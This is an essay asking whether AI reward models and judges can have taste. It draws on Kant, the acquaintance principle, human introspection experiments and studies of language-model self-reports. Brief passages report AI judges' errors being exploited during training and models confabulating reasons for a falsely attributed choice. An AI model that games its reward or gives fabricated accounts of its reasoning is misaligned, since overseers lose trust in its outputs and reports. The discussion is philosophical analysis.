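Kant's account of beauty supports an argument that no reward model can have taste:

1. To judge that a poem is beautiful, a person has to feel a certain kind of pleasure in it.
2. Hearing about someone else's pleasure doesn't give a person that feeling.
3. A reward model learns only from records of other people's responses.
4. So a reward model doesn't judge whether a poem is beautiful.

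In 1980 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim turned Kant's idea that people have to judge for themselves into what he called the acquaintance principle. It holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them on to others only within very narrow limits. The principle fits the way people talk. "It's a beautiful film, but I haven't seen it" sounds odd, while "It's a long film, but I haven't seen it" doesn't.

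The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) uses "pessimists" for people who oppose relying on others' verdicts and "optimists" for their opponents. The dispute is mostly about pure testimony, which is a verdict given without reasons. A preference pair is an example.

"Judgement" can mean appreciating a work or believing that it is good. The pessimists are right about appreciation almost by definition, because nobody can enjoy a film by reading that it is enjoyable. They need a further argument about belief, since a trusted friend's recommendation often seems a good reason to believe that a film is good. The argument about reward models shows that a model trained on verdicts may not appreciate a story, but not that the model will be wrong about which story is better.

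Meskin and Robson discuss a similar contrast. A friend can tell you the colour of a new car, but many philosophers think you can learn how a wine tastes only by tasting it. You could still learn from the friend that the wine is worth buying.

The acquaintance principle also has possible counterexamples. A good photograph can show that a painting is harmonious, and some conceptual art consists of an idea that a description conveys in full. Sauchelli argues in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* that conceptual art and other supposed counterexamples don't refute the principle. Nanay asks in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery* why anyone should read film critics if, as the principle implies, nothing they write can justify a reader's own verdict. One answer is that critics help readers notice things, as Sibley thought.

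A reward model doesn't clearly violate the acquaintance principle. Someone who repeats a review without reading the book relies on testimony about that book. A reward model processes the whole text of a new story and relies on other people only for what it learned from earlier stories. Human critics also learn partly from other critics. The model may not take pleasure in the story, however, so the argument depends on Kant as well as Wollheim.

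The philosopher Hopkins considers the principle ambiguous between two different positions. Philosophers also disagree about the "must" in it. Some think second-hand verdicts can't give us knowledge. Others think they may, but that we still shouldn't rely on them, perhaps because part of the value of art lies in working out our own response. This is a good reason for readers not to let an AI judge choose all their books, but no reason to expect its scores to be inaccurate.

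### The critic who feels nothing

The opposing view is that predicting verdicts well enough is all the competence there is:

1. We can assess a critic's competence only by what the critic does, such as choosing between works, explaining the choice and suggesting improvements.
2. Someone who could predict good judges' responses to any text could do all of these things.
3. So that person would be as competent as the good judges, with or without feelings.

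To test this, imagine a critic called Mara who feels nothing when she reads but always correctly predicts how the editor who prefers the stairs would respond. She would choose the same stories as the editor, and she could improve a draft by trying changes and predicting which ones the editor would like. If she can also predict the editor's reasons, and the editor's opinion after ten readings, it is hard to think of a task at the magazine that she would do worse than the editor. Less extreme cases are common. For example, a publisher who dislikes romance novels can learn which ones their readers will love.

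Mara doesn't get to enjoy reading, but this harms her and not the magazine. A more serious problem is that her standard comes from someone else. If the editor retired and every magazine hired a Mara to predict what the other Maras would choose, nobody's response would make one opening better than another. So somebody has to respond to stories, even if not every judge does.

Mara also repeats the editor's mistakes. Someone who perfectly predicted physicists' opinions in 1904 would have rejected the idea that time passes differently for different observers, which Einstein published a year later. A defender of the opposing view could ask for a prediction of what physicists would think after examining all the evidence. But that prediction would involve working out whether Einstein was right, which is what a good judge of physics does, so predicting opinions becomes more like judging as the predicted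 opinions improve.

The example therefore shows that a judge without feelings could be useful, as long as other people have them. It doesn't show that existing AI judges are good enough. Unlike Mara, who never makes a mistake, they make errors that a model can learn to exploit during training.

### Predicting a person's ratings

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested how close a machine can come to Mara. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. An AI interviewer then asked each person 35 questions, for example about subjects they liked and images that had given them goosebumps.

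The system combined a neural network with a language model. The network learned to predict ratings from the images, first for people in general and then for the person. The language model used the interview and the person's ratings to propose descriptions that might explain the person's taste, then scored how well each description fitted each photograph. A program learned to combine those scores with the network's prediction to produce a rating.

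The researchers tested the system on 45 of each person's photographs that it had not trained on. Its predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the neural network alone, so the language model reduced the error by only about 2%. Without the interview, the error was 0.552, so the interview itself contributed very little. On photographs that people had rated 5, the combined system's average error was 21% smaller than the network's, but there were only 59 such ratings.

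Five other participants also tried to predict each person's ratings of their 45 test photographs, after seeing that person's ratings of the other 255 and a summary of the interview. At least two weeks after the first session, everyone rated their own test photographs again. The system's average error was smaller than the human predictors' and smaller than the average difference between a person's first and second ratings. The table shows how often each method beat the best of the five human predictors.

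| Method | People for whom it beat the best human predictor |
|---|---|
| Combined system | 22 of 30 |
| Neural network alone | 22 of 30 |
| GPT-5, shown 12 of the person's ratings | 16 of 30 |
| The person's own second ratings | 14 of 30 |
| Average rating by the other 29 people | 8 of 30 |

The human predictors tended to err towards their own ratings. Someone who loved a photograph overestimated how much others would like it. Having one's own taste can therefore make it harder to predict someone else's, which gives a machine an advantage at this task.

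Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the person's future self. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the second rating adds variation of its own. Suppose each rating is the person's lasting opinion plus a passing mood, and that the moods are independent with a standard deviation of half a point. The person's two ratings then differ by 0.56 points on average, because both contain a mood. A system that predicted the lasting opinion exactly would miss the first rating by only 0.40 points on average, because only that rating's mood would affect the error. With an average error of 0.549 points, the system would still beat the second rating, even though its errors about the lasting opinion would be almost as large as the moods.

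The experiment also treats the first rating as the right answer. Suppose a participant takes up photography, realises that a sunset they rated 5 is garish, and now rates it 2. The experiment counts a difference of three points, while a system that still predicts 5 has no error. Taste includes the ability to improve in this way, and the system cannot distinguish an improvement from a change of mood.

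A rating may not express a judgement of quality. A person might give a photograph a 5 because the dog in it looks like their own. Kant would say this rating expresses a private interest rather than a judgement of beauty. Predicting the 5 correctly shows knowledge of the person, but it is little evidence of whether the photograph is good. Goree, Khoo and Crandall also draw on Kant's idea of disinterested judgement when they discuss such predictions in *Correct for Whom?*

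### How well people know their own reasons

If good judges had to know their own standards, people would often not qualify. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

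In another experiment, they gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full extract. Others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. Leaving out a passage changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact.

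Students who hadn't read the missing passages predicted about the same effects that the other students reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what ought to move a reader, not by observing their own minds. The experiment had so few readers that it could have missed a small effect. The researchers also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in general.

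*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment confuse a mental process with its causes, and observing one's mind with reasoning about it afterwards. On this view, a shopper could know what it was like to compare the stockings without knowing that their position affected the result. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know which features of a story caused an editor's verdict.

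People may not notice when someone switches their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting every sign that they had noticed, including in a later interview.

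Some participants justified the swapped choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. A developer who collects judges' reasons along with their verdicts would therefore have trouble telling which reasons were genuine.

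The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These were quick choices with little at stake, though. An editor who has spent an hour arguing about a piece of writing would presumably notice if a colleague swapped it for a different one.

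Looking for reasons can also change a person's judgment. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. Wilson and Schooler argued that people asked for reasons may focus on poor criteria and then base their choices on them. For instance, a student might find it easier to write about a jam's lumps than about its flavour.

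In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. A judge who uses a rubric does much the same thing, so rubrics could have this effect on human judges of writing.

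Moving away from the experts isn't always a mistake, since the students may have liked different jams. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that preferences formed this way could be seen as better informed and less impulsive, although they suspect the change can do harm. Reasons can also be useful when they misdescribe the judge's thinking. The editor may be mistaken about why the kettle was annoying, but a colleague can still check whether it matters later in the story.

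### What language models can report about themselves

Researchers can test a language model's self-knowledge more directly than a person's, because they can change its internal state and see whether its reports change. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers can find a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, add the pattern while the model is working, and ask the model whether it notices anything.

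*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which models sometimes noticed that researchers had added a concept and correctly named it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 identified an added pattern for text in capital letters. It reported the addition immediately, so it probably hadn't inferred it from oddities in its own answer.

Such tests need trials in which the researchers add no concept, because otherwise a model that always claimed to notice one would seem perfect. With these trials included, researchers can check whether the model reports a concept more often when one is present. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), half the trials were of this kind, and the model's instructions stated that proportion.

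Even correct reports may contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described the added concept as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* warns that the model may have made up these descriptions because the question suggested them. People's explanations for swapped photographs raise a similar problem.

These tests show that a model has some access to its current internal state. They don't show that the model felt anything, because a mechanism that detects unusual activations could produce the same report without any experience. They also provide little evidence that a model can identify its own standards. A model might detect an activation pattern for capital letters but be unable to tell how much weight it gives to novelty when it compares research proposals.

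*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Researchers asked models why they had rejected a possible answer, changed the text to remove the stated objection, and had the models answer again. If the stated reason had mattered, the models should have switched to the rejected answer more often after this change than after an unrelated one. When the two kinds of change read about equally naturally, the odds of a switch were two or three times as high after the relevant change, though the smaller result could easily be chance.

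The relevant edits differed from the others in several ways, so the models may have switched for another reason, such as detecting that someone had altered the text. Nearly all the questions were about birth and death dates, parents or film directors. A missing date is a much clearer reason for rejecting an answer than a gimmick is for rejecting a story.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted the card trick to language models. DeepSeek-V3 chose between chatbot responses and gave reasons, and the experimenters then spoke as if it had chosen the other response. The model objected in 99 of 100 cases. Its original choice was still in the conversation for it to read, so it is unfair to compare this result with that of people, who did far worse with the faces.

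In one case where its preference had been weak, the model accepted the false choice. It had first called response A unhelpful and praised response B for steering towards practical steps. After the switch, it praised A for being focused and called B a confusing tangent. The second set of reasons was as fluent as the first, but the two sets can't both explain the original choice.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when researchers showed it to them as their own, but not when researchers attributed it to another model. In the second case, models changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Telling a model that someone else wrote its draft might therefore help it revise, although the experiment did not test creative writing.

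Labels also affect a model's apparent point of view. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models rated candidates and technologies that matched their perceived identity higher in about 65.6% of match-ups. Models given a false identity favoured the options that matched it. A preference that a line of instructions can change isn't a lasting point of view, though a developer could make it last by keeping the instructions the same.

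### Does judgement need a stake in the world?

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a judge has to care about what is true. The book distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", the kind of calculation at which computers excel. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same subject, describes judgement as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". The argument runs roughly as follows:

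1. To judge something, one has to be able to tell it apart from a description of it.
2. One also has to let the thing correct the description when the two don't match.
3. Only someone to whom it matters how the world is can do this.
4. Nothing matters to existing AI systems.
5. So they can reckon but not judge.

drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from the book. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith's point is that the computer can't distinguish the particular stick that the person meant from whatever stick fits the description "the one in the slot".

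For the fourth step, Smith uses the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase that AI systems don't "give a damn". According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, this is because the results of their calculations mean nothing to them.

The USB example applies better to some judgement-based tasks than to others. A judge of story openings has the actual words, and one copy of the kettle line is as good as another. A research proposal only describes an experiment that nobody has run, so it may look excellent and still fail for a reason that isn't in the text. A judge of proposals has to keep in mind the difference between the description and the experiment. Smith's argument is therefore more of a challenge to AI judges of research than to those of prose, although a judge of prose can still be wrong about how readers will respond.

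The third step is doubtful even for research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than experts when a program scored the results. The model learned from the results which ideas were bad and changed its plans, whether or not the results mattered to it. Smith could reply that the stake belonged to the people who chose the score because they cared about the problem. That seems right, but it means a useful judge can rely on other people's stakes, just as Mara relies on an editor's feelings.

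Having a stake can also make judgement worse. A novelist who needs the money may not want to see that a chapter is dull, and Hume wanted critics to set aside friendships and rivalries. Smith asks for dispassionate thought, so the relevant stake must be in getting the answer right rather than in getting a particular answer. People often lack that stake too. For example, a volunteer judging a story prize may skim the three-hundredth entry just to finish.

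If Smith replied that the volunteer is only reckoning at that moment, then magazines and prizes would already depend heavily on reckoning, and the distinction wouldn't separate people from machines. Smith also associates judgement with wisdom and even virtue, which makes it an ideal that few verdicts meet. drossbucket finds it hard to tell which parts of the account describe a specific mechanism and which sketch a future theory. Without a specific mechanism, there is no clear test of whether an AI system has begun to judge.

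A modest version of the argument is more convincing. If nothing matters to an AI judge, it has no reason of its own to question the instructions or to object that a high-scoring story is dull, so someone who does care has to check the judge's choices.

### Does a self have to form early in training?

Another argument starts from how people acquire taste. A student who chooses a research question, does the experiments and finds that nobody cares about the answer learns something about choosing questions. A student who carries out a supervisor's plan learns mostly how to carry out plans. Applied to language models, the argument is this:

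1. Taste improves when someone makes choices, sees the results and revises the standards behind the choices.
2. Reinforcement learning mainly changes the parts of a model that helped to produce the rewarded text.
3. During pretraining, the longest stage, a model makes no choices that affect what it sees next. It only predicts text that other people wrote.
4. Later training mostly sharpens what pretraining has already formed, and can't easily add a new way of seeing things.
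5. So a model needs to make choices and learn from their results early in training if it is to develop a taste of its own.

If a model's choices shape what it learns, and what it learns shapes its next choices, it may develop lasting concerns that differ from those of the people whose text it read. Such a model would be self-aware mainly in the sense of having a lasting point of view. Its self-awareness would also include some knowledge of its own abilities, since whether a project is a good choice depends on what the model can do.

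An experiment with kittens gives the first step some support. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around, and its movements drove a small gondola that carried the other, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kitten learned to guide its movements by sight normally. The kitten in the gondola didn't stretch out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface, and didn't avoid visible drops.

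But coordinating paws with eyes is a skill of movement, so it isn't surprising that learning it takes movement. Taste in fiction may be different, since many good critics have never written a novel, although they did choose which books to read and found out whether they liked them.

The claim that pretraining determines so much is also uncertain. Creative-writing students who had disliked prompted AI text came to like it after the model was fine-tuned on one author's works, so late training can evidently change a model's prose a great deal. A defender of the claim could reply that the model learned to imitate an existing author's taste rather than develop its own.

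Learning from one's choices doesn't require a self in any rich sense. AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, so from the beginning its own moves determined which positions it trained on. It became far stronger than any person without a personality or concerns outside chess. However, every chess game gave it a clear result to learn from, which writing a story doesn't. A model that chose its own writing projects would still need someone to judge the stories. If that judge rewarded a habit such as mentioning warm kettles, letting the model choose from early in training would only give it more time to learn the habit.

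A version of the kitten experiment could test the argument with two identical models trained from scratch. One would choose what to read and which stories to attempt, and training would adjust those choices according to how the stories turned out. The other would get the same reading and assignments in the same order but would choose nothing. Blind readers could then compare the stories each model wrote and the drafts each picked from a new set. To test whether the timing matters, a third model would begin making choices only after pretraining. If it did as well as the model that chose from the start, taste would not depend on a self that forms early.
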